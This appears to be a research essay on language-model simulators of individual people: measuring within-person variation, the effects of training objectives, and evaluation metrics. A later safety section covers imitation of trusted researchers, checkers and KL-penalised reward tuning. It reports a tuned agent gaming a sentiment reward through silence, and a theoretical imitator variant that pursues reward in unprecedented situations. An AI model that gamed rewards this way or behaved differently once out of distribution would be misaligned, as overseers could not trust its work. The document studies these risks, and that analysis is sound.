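To check whether training has preserved a person's rare responses, a builder needs to know how that person's answers to the same request vary. Most experiments on simulated individuals measure other kinds of variation, so a simulator can do well in them while giving the same answer every time or giving another person's answers.

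### Three kinds of spread

Suppose a hundred people each answer the same fifty questions several times. Answers to the same question vary across people, and one person's answers vary across questions. A person may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and only this variation belongs to that person's distribution, p(y|x).

The spread across questions is the easiest to reproduce, because some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared simulated people with the real ones on 17 decision tasks. Across questions, the correlations between a person's answers and her simulator's were medium to large. When they compared answers to a single question across people, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range expected by chance.

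The spread across people is harder to interpret, because it has two sources. If everyone answers a question once on a numerical scale, then

variance of single answers = variance of people's long-run averages + average variance of one person's repeated answers

A study that collects one answer per person can measure only the total variation in answers. A group of simulators could match that total even if each one always gave the same answer, provided they differed enough from one another.

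### Data on repeated answers

Repeated answers are scarce, and most studies that have them asked each question only twice. One of the larger collections, Twin-2K-500, comes from a survey in which about 2,000 Americans answered some of the questions again after a median of about four weeks. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used 49 of these questions to split each answer into parts:

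answer = average answer to the question + stable signal + noise

A person's deviation from the average has a stable part, which both occasions share, and noise, which changes between them. The stable part made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8%. Of the 61.2%, only 6.4 percentage points came from some people's tendency to answer everything high or low, and the other 54.8 came from people's views on particular questions.

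Ahn and colleagues treat the noise as a limit on how accurate predictions can be, since no model can predict it from information about the person. A simulator should still reproduce the amount of noise, because it is the spread across repeated answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) makes the most direct comparison of that spread. The researchers ran interview-based simulations of 200 people twice and compared the results with answers the same people gave two weeks apart. A later version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

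| Questions | Simulator gives the same answer twice | Person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (150 questions) | 96% | 80% |
| Personality questionnaire (44 questions) | 92% | 58% |
| Economic games (5 choices) | 89% | 53% |

The people changed their answers roughly four to five times as often as their simulators did. These percentages estimate the average collision probability, the measure of variety that Skobelev and colleagues used, so the simulators were much too repetitive. Some of the people may have changed their minds for good between the two sessions, which would exaggerate the gap. A low sampling temperature could also explain part of the gap.

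People's answers to reasoning problems also vary a good deal. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), a person's test and retest answers were on average more alike than the answers of two different people. But whether two sets of answers came from the same person explained only a small part of the variation in how much they differed.

A comparison by Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, shows how easily variation between people is confused with variation within one person. They built synthetic respondents from the profiles of European Social Survey participants and put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 profiles. The variance between runs was 12% of the human variance that the profiles left unexplained. But the survey had asked each participant only once, so the human figure mostly reflects differences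 between people with similar profiles, plus an unknown amount of variation within each person. If the participants' answers were as noisy as those in Twin-2K-500, the model's variance between runs would be about a quarter of one person's. This estimate is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

Two answers per question are enough to estimate how often people repeat themselves on average, but they provide little information about rare responses. A response that a person gives 5% of the time has a 90% chance of appearing in neither answer.

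### Simulators built by prompting

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a particular real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions into GPT-4.1's prompt. They then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions. On 154 of 164 outcomes, the answers had a smaller standard deviation across twins than across people.

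Peng and colleagues attribute this to the base model. They compare it to a prior that information about the person should update, and conclude that the twins stayed too close to it. To test this, they had the model answer without any information about the person. As a fraction of the full range of possible answers, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from these default answers and 0.252 away from the real people's answers. They were only 0.132 away from answers based on demographic information alone. The effect resembles the pull of a reference model under a KL penalty, but prompting has no penalty weight β that a builder could lower.

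Each person answered once, so the missing spread could come from twins that were too alike, from twins that varied too little on repetition, or from both. Ahn and colleagues' analysis of the same studies helps to separate these. They used answers generated at temperature zero, where a twin practically always repeats itself, and found a median spread of 63% of the human level. If 61.2% of the human variance is stable, twins that always gave their person's long-run average would have a spread of √0.612, or 78% of the human level. The lack of repeated variation therefore explains only part of the gap. (This is approximate, since temperature zero gives the most probable answer instead of the average one, and the 61.2% comes from a different set of questions.)

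Common accuracy scores improve only slightly when a model is given information about the person it simulates. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance from the person's answer. Twins, which had this information, scored 0.748, the same model without it scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Personal information made a larger difference to the correlation between simulated and real answers across people, which was 0.197 for the twins and 0.080 for the model without that information.

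Ahn and colleagues tried an even simpler baseline, which predicts that everyone will give the average of other people's answers. It was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined. They also reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

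### Variety that belongs to other people

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by supervised learning on the participants' earlier answers and tested it on the new studies. Ahn and colleagues compared its answers with those of the prompted twins, both at temperature zero:

| Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across twins, as a share of the human spread | 63% | 93% |
| Person-specific signal recovered, in points of human variance | 4.31 | 1.71 |
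| Correlation between twins' and people's average answers | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance between those averages, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 |

The person-specific signal here is the part of a person's view on a particular question that her general tendency to answer high or low does not explain. Fine-tuning brought the spread close to the human level but cut this signal by more than half.

The spread of answers and the share of variance explained can move in opposite directions because the spread doesn't depend on who gives which answer. In another test, Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the prompted twins' answers to other participants in the same study. This left the spread unchanged but reduced the share of variance the twins explained from 4.44% to at most 0.036%.

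At temperature zero there is almost no random variation, so the added variety in the fine-tuned twins' answers was not simply noise. A model that couldn't tell two people apart would have given them the same answer, so this model was responding to differences between the profiles, but often not in the way the real people differed. Likelihood training on many people can therefore restore variety that belongs to other people. A simulator of the person in the worked example could reject 5% of plans, as she does, but for reasons that matter only to her colleagues.

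General damage from fine-tuning may explain some of the lost signal. The fine-tuned model also became much worse at predicting average answers, and Peng and colleagues noticed that it followed instructions less well. In a second pair of models, the signal fell even more, from 5.67 to 0.52 points, but the fine-tuned model's developers did not report which loss function they used. Both fine-tuned models learned from many people. A model fine-tuned only on one person's replies can't pick up variety from other participants, though it can keep some from pretraining.

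Zhang and Ma found a similar effect without any training. They adjusted twins' answers after the fact so that their overall distribution matched the human one, and the correlations across people consistently fell.

Ahn and colleagues' data also include a comparison of training objectives. Another team had fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 170 social science studies, producing one version with SFT and one with DPO, the method that DIAL used to train on preference pairs. The table shows the share of variance in people's deviations that each version explained:

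| Model | Studies used in training | 40 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| DPO | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

SFT did much better than DPO on familiar studies but worse on new ones, which is consistent with over-training on single replies. The correlation between SFT's average answers and the human averages also fell from 0.905 on familiar studies to 0.496 on new ones.

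This is weak evidence that DPO is a good way to simulate individuals. On new studies, the DPO version did hardly better than a model with no fine-tuning, which was not the model the two versions started from. Ahn and colleagues scored one released copy of each version, on slightly different sets of answers. They used temperature zero, so the results reflect each model's most probable answer and can't show which objective better preserves the frequency of a rare one.

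### People with extreme traits

A pull toward average answers does the most harm to people who are far from average. The simulator may drop something such a person says often, because few other people say it.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. Four models read each user's posts, typically around 870 words, and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits and measured the error separately for users in the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter of each trait.

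GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50, lower than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large population sample. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open users, 0.4 for the middle group and 0.2 for the most open. Two smaller models had an error of 0.47 on this trait without reading any posts. The users in this dataset were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that rated everyone as fairly open would look accurate on average.

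When the researchers gave the models a user's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 produced the most consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that some of its errors came from failing to infer the traits from the posts. The models are old and the sample is small, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current systems. The method of splitting errors by how unusual a person is would work with any simulator.

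### Measures of omission and invention

A builder can evaluate a simulator of one person with several measures, most of which favor one kind of training. The table gives results for five of them on the worked example, with two extreme simulators added. These results hold if the person would disown only the bland praise and the judge in the last row picks the more typical reply as the real one.

| Measure | Perfect copy | Broad | Narrow | Always approves | All four equally |
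|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of her replies | −0.753 | −0.853 | −0.901 | −∞ | −1.386 |
| Chance that 20 samples include a rejection | 64% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Share of replies she disowns | 0.1% | 10% | 0.05% | 0% | 25% |
| Probability placed on the wrong replies | 0% | 9.9% | 5.0% | 30% | 45% |
| Win rate against her real replies | 50% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 65% | 21% |

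Held-out log-likelihood, in the first row, is the average log-probability the simulator gives to recorded replies it did not train on. Like forward KL, it detects omissions better than inventions, and it favors SFT. With 20 held-out replies, the narrow simulator scores better than the broad one whenever all 20 are approvals or requests for data, which happens 35% of the time. A builder would need around 1,400 held-out replies for the broad simulator's advantage to be two standard errors above zero.

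Most of the log-probability of a real email depends on its wording, so a builder should score the decision in the email separately. The builder has to compute the probabilities with the temperature and any truncation that the simulator will use, or the score will miss responses that those settings remove.

Coverage measures whether a batch of simulated replies to a request includes one like the person's real reply. It detects omissions only if the builder reports it separately for rare responses. With 20 samples per request, average coverage is 98% for the perfect copy and 95% for the narrow simulator, although the narrow one has lost nearly all the rejections. Coverage also rewards too much variety. The simulator that gives all four replies equally often has an average coverage of 99.7%, higher than the perfect copy's. Coverage therefore favors mass-covering objectives and high temperatures.

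Measuring coverage in free text requires a rule for when two replies are alike. Suchecki and Florès describe a measure for surveys, the respondent coverage gap, which compares each person's distance from the nearest simulated respondent with the distances between real people. A builder could apply the same comparison to one person's recorded replies. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) provides a distance measure for style. Two product reviews were 0.197 apart on average when the same author wrote both, and 0.371 when different authors did.

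Simulated replies should be about as far from the person's real replies as the real replies are from one another. A much smaller distance can be a sign of copying. Of the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to imitate authors best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the sample texts far more than human authors reuse their own. A distance based on style can't replace a check on decisions, because the person may write approvals and rejections in the same style.

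The most direct measure of invention is the share of simulated replies that the person marks as ones she would never send. She would have to read about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an invention that makes up 1% of the output. The measure doesn't detect omissions, so the simulator that always approves gets a perfect score. The measure therefore favors reverse KL and other mode-seeking objectives, as well as low temperatures.

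The replies she reads should include some of her real ones, without saying which they are. In the VariErr study, annotators rejected about 11% of their own earlier labels. If she disowned her own emails at that rate, she would disown about 11% of the perfect copy's replies and about 20% of the broad simulator's. She may also be more likely to disown her rare replies than her usual ones, which would make a simulator that produces the rare ones look worse.

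Of these methods, only repeated questioning samples her distribution directly. The builder puts the same requests to her several times, far enough apart that she doesn't just recall her last answer, and compares her frequencies with the simulator's. The fourth row of the table gives the total probability that the simulator would have to move to match her. This total counts both kinds of error equally, so it favors neither direction of KL. The broad simulator does worse because it puts more probability on invented responses than the narrow one takes away from real ones. A builder who cares more about rejections should compare the rejection rates separately.

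With only one reply per request, a builder can still check calibration by testing whether responses the simulator gives 5% of the time make up about 5% of her replies. But a simulator that rejects 5% of plans at random would pass this check even if she rejects only plans with faulty figures. The builder can find out whether her rejections are random by showing her the rejected plans again later. Suppose she rejected 20 of 400 plans. On the second showing, she would reject about one of the 20 if her rejections were random, and about 19 if she were reacting to faulty figures, as in the earlier example.

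The win rate, used in Turing-RL, detects invented responses that look out of character but mostly misses lost responses. It favors simulators trained with a judge's reward, although its ideal value is 50%.

None of these measures shows by itself whether the simulator has learned this person or people like her. To find out, a builder can adapt Ahn and colleagues' reassignment test: train simulators of several of her coworkers in the same way and score each one on her held-out replies. If a coworker's simulator predicts her rejections as well as her own does, the variety in her simulator's replies probably isn't specific to her.

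### An experiment to compare the objectives

No experiment described so far trains simulators of one person on the same records with different objectives and then compares them with that person's repeated answers. Wang and colleagues came close by using several kinds of training on the same users, but they had only one real reply per context and generated only one simulated reply for each.

Such an experiment would need a volunteer who has a large file of past replies and is available for several months. The researchers would write 100 new requests and put each one to her four times, mixed in with other work and with details such as names changed. If the plans in 20 of the requests contained a hidden flaw, this would give 80 replies to flawed plans and 320 to sound ones. Flaws would be more common than in her real work, so the researchers would have to compare rejection rates separately for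 flawed and sound plans. At the end, she would review her unusual replies so the researchers could separate slips from considered answers.

They would then train simulators from the same pretrained model on the same file of earlier replies. The objectives would include SFT, reverse KL toward a teacher that has her records, adversarial imitation, and similarity and human-likeness rewards with and without a KL penalty. Each objective would need several random seeds, because some earlier comparisons rest on single runs. Every simulator would answer each request about a thousand times, at temperature 1 and without truncation.

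The choice of when to stop training could decide the result. Selecting every model by held-out log-likelihood would favor SFT, and selecting by win rate would favor training on the judge's reward. The researchers could avoid this by recording the rates of rejection and bland praise throughout training, so readers can compare the objectives at any point.

Based on the earlier derivations, the training objectives should differ most clearly when the model can't detect the flaws. SFT should then roughly reproduce the rejection rate in her records, while reverse KL and a similarity reward without a penalty should lose most or all of the rejections.

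Researchers could run a cheaper pilot with a language model in place of the volunteer. They would know the model's probabilities exactly and could sample as many replies as they liked. Damani and colleagues' puzzle experiment, which had a known rate of cheating, was a partial version of this. The pilot would show whether each objective can recover a response known to have a 5% probability from one reply per request. The result might not hold for people, whose answers may change less smoothly from one request to the next than a language model's.

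## Effects of omission and invention when a simulated researcher is run many times

In AI safety, a simulator could stand in for a researcher a developer trusts. The developer could ask it for many independent drafts, or let it work for long stretches in which each message builds on the last. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the main reason for trusting such a system in his Arbital post *Against mimicry*. He writes that a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, "never does anything you wouldn't do".

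That promise rules out inventions but not omissions. Much of a researcher's value comes from things she does rarely, such as noticing a flaw, dissenting or changing her mind. Running the simulator many times magnifies both kinds of error, and which one does more damage depends largely on whether anyone checks the output.

### Many drafts with a checker

Suppose the plan in the worked example is flawed, and the person has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw each time she reads it afresh. A simulator with the same rate has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding the flaw at least once in 50 independent drafts. The simulator trained with a generous judge and a KL penalty toward the pretrained model rejects the plan 0.17% of the time, so it has an 8% chance of finding the flaw in 50 drafts. It would need about 1,760 drafts to have a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 59 for the first simulator.

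A checker who can confirm a real flaw and discard everything else should therefore prefer the broad simulator. Across 50 drafts, it has a 92% chance of raising the flaw at least once, compared with 4.9% for the narrow simulator, and a checker cannot recover an objection that is missing from every draft. The broad simulator's drafts also contain about five lines of bland praise, compared with almost none from the narrow simulator, but these take only moments to discard.

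The checker matters because a count of rejections is weak evidence that a plan is flawed. A simulator that rejects 5% of plans at random will reject a sound plan at least once in 92% of batches. Inventions are also harder to discard when they resemble what the checker is looking for. If the broad simulator's 10% were made-up flaws instead of praise, a checker who wrongly accepted one in a hundred would accept at least one in 4.9% of batches. If the checker wrongly accepted one in ten, the figure would be 39%. More drafts therefore require a more accurate checker.

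The 92% also assumes that each draft has an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw. A simulator that always catches one flaw in twenty and never the others has the same average, but 50 of its drafts are no better than one. If half the flaws have a 10% chance of being caught per draft and the rest have none, 50 drafts find the flaw about half the time. A builder can check whether the assumption holds by sampling repeatedly on plans with known flaws.

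### Long runs without a checker

When each step builds on the last and nobody reads the output, a single invention can spoil everything that follows. The broad simulator has a 10% chance of producing bland praise at each step, so only 0.5% of its 50-step runs contain none. The narrow simulator's chance is 0.05% per step, so 97.5% of its runs contain none.

Omissions matter here too, because a rejection can correct an earlier mistake. Suppose a run goes off course when bland praise lets a bad step through and returns when the simulator next rejects something. If praise has probability d per step and rejection has probability c, the chance of being off course after n steps is

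d/(c+d) · [ 1 − (1−c−d)ⁿ ]

| Outcome | Perfect copy | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rejection in 50 drafts | 92% | 92% | 4.9% |
| No bland praise in 50 steps | 95% | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| Off course after 50 steps | 1.8% | 67% | 2.4% |
| Off course after 1,000 steps | 2.0% | 67% | 26% |

After 50 steps, the narrow simulator is nearly as reliable as a perfect copy. After 1,000 steps, it is 13 times as likely as the copy to be off course, because it almost never corrects the few mistakes it makes. It also does badly when a run starts from a flawed plan, since it has only a 4.9% chance of objecting even once in 50 steps. The narrow simulator is therefore most clearly the better choice for unsupervised runs when they are fairly short and start from a sound plan.

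Occasional checks make the broad simulator more usable. If a checker inspects the work every five steps and restarts any stretch that contains an invention, 59% of stretches pass. A 50-step run then takes about 17 stretches, including restarts, instead of 10.

### When the simulator cannot do what the person does

Christiano thinks the copycat idea is more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed, because a machine usually can't match a person exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

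Training with either direction of KL would push the robot toward failure, but for different reasons. Failing every time has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time. Stacking slowly has an infinite reverse KL because the person never does it. Forward KL is infinite for every policy, since the robot can't produce the fast stack, but maximum likelihood training would still raise the probability of failure, the only recorded behavior the robot can produce.

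A simulated researcher could go wrong in the same way. If the real researcher finds most flaws by reworking the figures and the model can't do that, the model may resemble her most closely by copying the days when she missed the flaw.

One way around this is to compare behavior in broader categories. If the builder records only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the robot can match the person perfectly by stacking slowly in 95% of trials. The builder then has to choose the categories well, because if all rejections count as the same, objecting to the wrong figure scores as well as objecting to the right one.

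In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person work in a way that is easy to imitate. Hugh, a human, always completes the task but tries to pass as the AI system, Arthur. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced each output. As long as Eva can tell success from failure, Arthur can't pass as Hugh without completing the task. A researcher in Hugh's position might write out every calculation in steps small enough for the model to follow.

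The method can teach Arthur only behavior that he and Hugh can both produce and that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns no way of moving. The method also needs the person's cooperation, so it can't use an existing mailbox. And it trains the simulator on how she works for the machine's benefit instead of how she normally works.

Christiano expects Eva to provide some protection, since Eva could treat a catastrophic action as a sign that it came from Arthur and reject it. This protects against inventions much better than against omissions, which Eva, like any discriminator, could hardly detect from single replies.

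### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

If trust rests on the simulator doing nothing the person wouldn't do, a small reverse KL is the more useful guarantee. Let a be the probability that an event happens in a run by the person, and b its probability in a run by the simulator. Grouping all possible runs by whether the event happens can only lower the divergence, so

b · ln(b/a) + (1−b) · ln[ (1−b)/(1−a) ] ≤ KL(q‖p)

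Suppose the person would cause an event once in a billion runs. If the simulator's reverse KL over the whole run is 0.1 nats, its probability of causing the event in a run is below 0.7%. A forward KL of 0.1 nats would allow a probability of 9.5%.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that has a guarantee in this direction without needing the person's probabilities in advance. It keeps many candidate models of her and weights each by how well that model has predicted her actions. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any model with substantial weight assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks her to act instead.

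Suppose the remaining candidates are the person's true distribution, the broad simulator and the narrow one. The lowest probabilities among the three are 62% for approval, 23% for a request for data, 0.1% for rejection and 0.05% for praise. These add up to about 85%, so the imitator asks the person the other 15% of the time. Counting her own answers, praise makes up 0.065% of replies, which is below her normal rate, but rejections make up only 0.84%, about a sixth of her normal rate. The caution that reduces invented responses also reduces rare but real ones until her answers have ruled out the narrow simulator.

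Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept this asymmetry. They note that the demonstrator (the person being imitated) may cause some events that the imitator never would, but any event possible under the imitator is also possible under the demonstrator. They prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, and that an event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability under the demonstrator does. Their setting allows both the environment and the demonstrator to change over time and requires no restarts. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, no client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

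The proven bound is far weaker than that performance. Consider an example with 50 steps, four possible replies, a starting weight of 0.1 on the true model, and a caution setting that gives at least a 90% chance of keeping that model under consideration. The bound is then below 100% only for events that the person would cause with a probability below about 10⁻⁵⁹⁰⁰. It therefore gives no numerical assurance about a run of 50 emails, although the imitator may do much better than its worst case. The proof also assumes that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts.

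### Reward tuning in unfamiliar situations

A developer might instead train the simulator to imitate the researcher, then tune it to do better work, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty may not keep the simulator close to the researcher.

Imitation makes KL(p‖ref) small and the penalty keeps KL(q‖ref) small, but neither limits KL(q‖p). Suppose the person never gives a certain response, while the reference model and the tuned simulator both give it 1% of the time. Then KL(p‖ref) is 0.01 nats and KL(q‖ref) is zero, but KL(q‖p) is infinite.

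Reward tuning can then amplify the reference model's inventions. If the reference model gives a response with probability b, making that response certain incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/b) nats. With the broad simulator as the reference, the penalty for always praising is 2.3 nats per reply, compared with 6.9 if the reference were the person.

Over a long run, the average negative log-probability per reply can fall sharply, because language models tend to continue patterns. Suppose the broad simulator gives praise a 10% chance in each of the first three replies and, after three in a row, a 99% chance in every later one. Fifty consecutive lines of praise then have a total negative log-probability of 7.4 nats, compared with 115 if the chance stayed at 10%.

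Cohen and colleagues observed this effect with Mixtral, a pretrained language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies and had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came early, and staying silent afterwards added little. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time.

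With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers repeatedly answer with silence in even that share of real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral's. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total budget left silence about equally common at 10 nats and made it more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total KL of a run instead of the KL per token.

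Their theoretical argument for why more records may not help concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each model has a variant that behaves identently until something unprecedented happens and then pursues the reward. Her records fit both equally well. If the variant takes 20 extra bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth of the original model's weight, and switching to it adds at most 14 nats of KL divergence. Running copies of a researcher could easily create unprecedented situations, since her past email includes no replies to a copy of herself.

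No real system is such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say their experiment doesn't test every step of the theory. In particular, silence was a simple behavior, but its simplicity didn't come from earning the most reward. The experiment does show a tuned agent exploiting behavior that an imitative model had failed to rule out.

Without reward tuning, the danger is much smaller. In this example, plain sampling would follow the variant in about one run in a million, though a million independent runs would have a 61% chance of including it at least once. Picking one draft out of 50 can multiply a response's probability by at most 50, so the variant's probability would be at most about one in 21,000. Reward tuning with a budget of 14 nats could make the simulator follow the variant every time. A developer who wants better work from a simulator therefore has a safety reason to use a checker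 to pick among drafts instead of reward tuning.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a related worry, arguing that a flexible model trained on human decisions will probably learn to plan, but not exactly as the person does. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced imitators would pose an extinction risk. A general counterargument to such worries is that a model with different aims would predict the person's replies badly, so training would remove it. This counterargument is strongest for situations like those in her records, because a difference that appears only in new situations doesn't make predictions of her recorded replies worse.

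For reward tuning, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator's minimum probabilities as the reference. If the true model is among those the imitator considers, these minimums never exceed the person's own probabilities, so any KL budget that limits departure from them also limits departure from her. With the three candidates above, always praising would use 7.6 nats of the budget per reply, but always rejecting would use 6.9 instead of 3.0, so her rare responses also become harder to reach. No practical version exists yet for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible.

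### Assistants trained against simulated users

An experiment with simulated users shows how a simulator's errors can carry over to what developers build with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model after SFT on users' messages from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with AI assistants.

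They then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two of the assistants side by side, for at least five turns. The table also gives results on WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users, and judges' scores out of 100 for conversations with each simulator.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | WildBench wins against original | Wins against original with people |
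|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In conversations with people, the assistant trained on the role-playing user did no better than the original assistant and lost to the other trained assistant in 57.3% of comparisons. The two trained assistants look equally good when judged only by conversations with the role-playing user.

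Suh and colleagues attribute this to what the role-playing user leaves out. Its messages are cooperative and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant that never meets such behavior in training doesn't learn to handle it. In conversations with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on a role-playing user fell further behind as the conversation went on. (That comparison used a version whose opening messages came from real users.)

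Giving the role-playing user real opening messages and varied personas raised the trained assistant's WildBench win rate against the original to 61.3%, still below 68.4%. A larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant further gain, but a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned user raised the rate to 75.0%.

The two simulators differ in what they invent as well as what they omit, since the role-playing user's unusually tidy messages are a kind of invention. Both simulate users in general, and SFT was the only training objective used for the simulators. Researchers could test the objective's effect by fine-tuning simulators on the same messages with forward and reverse KL, training an assistant against each, and comparing how the assistants perform with real users.
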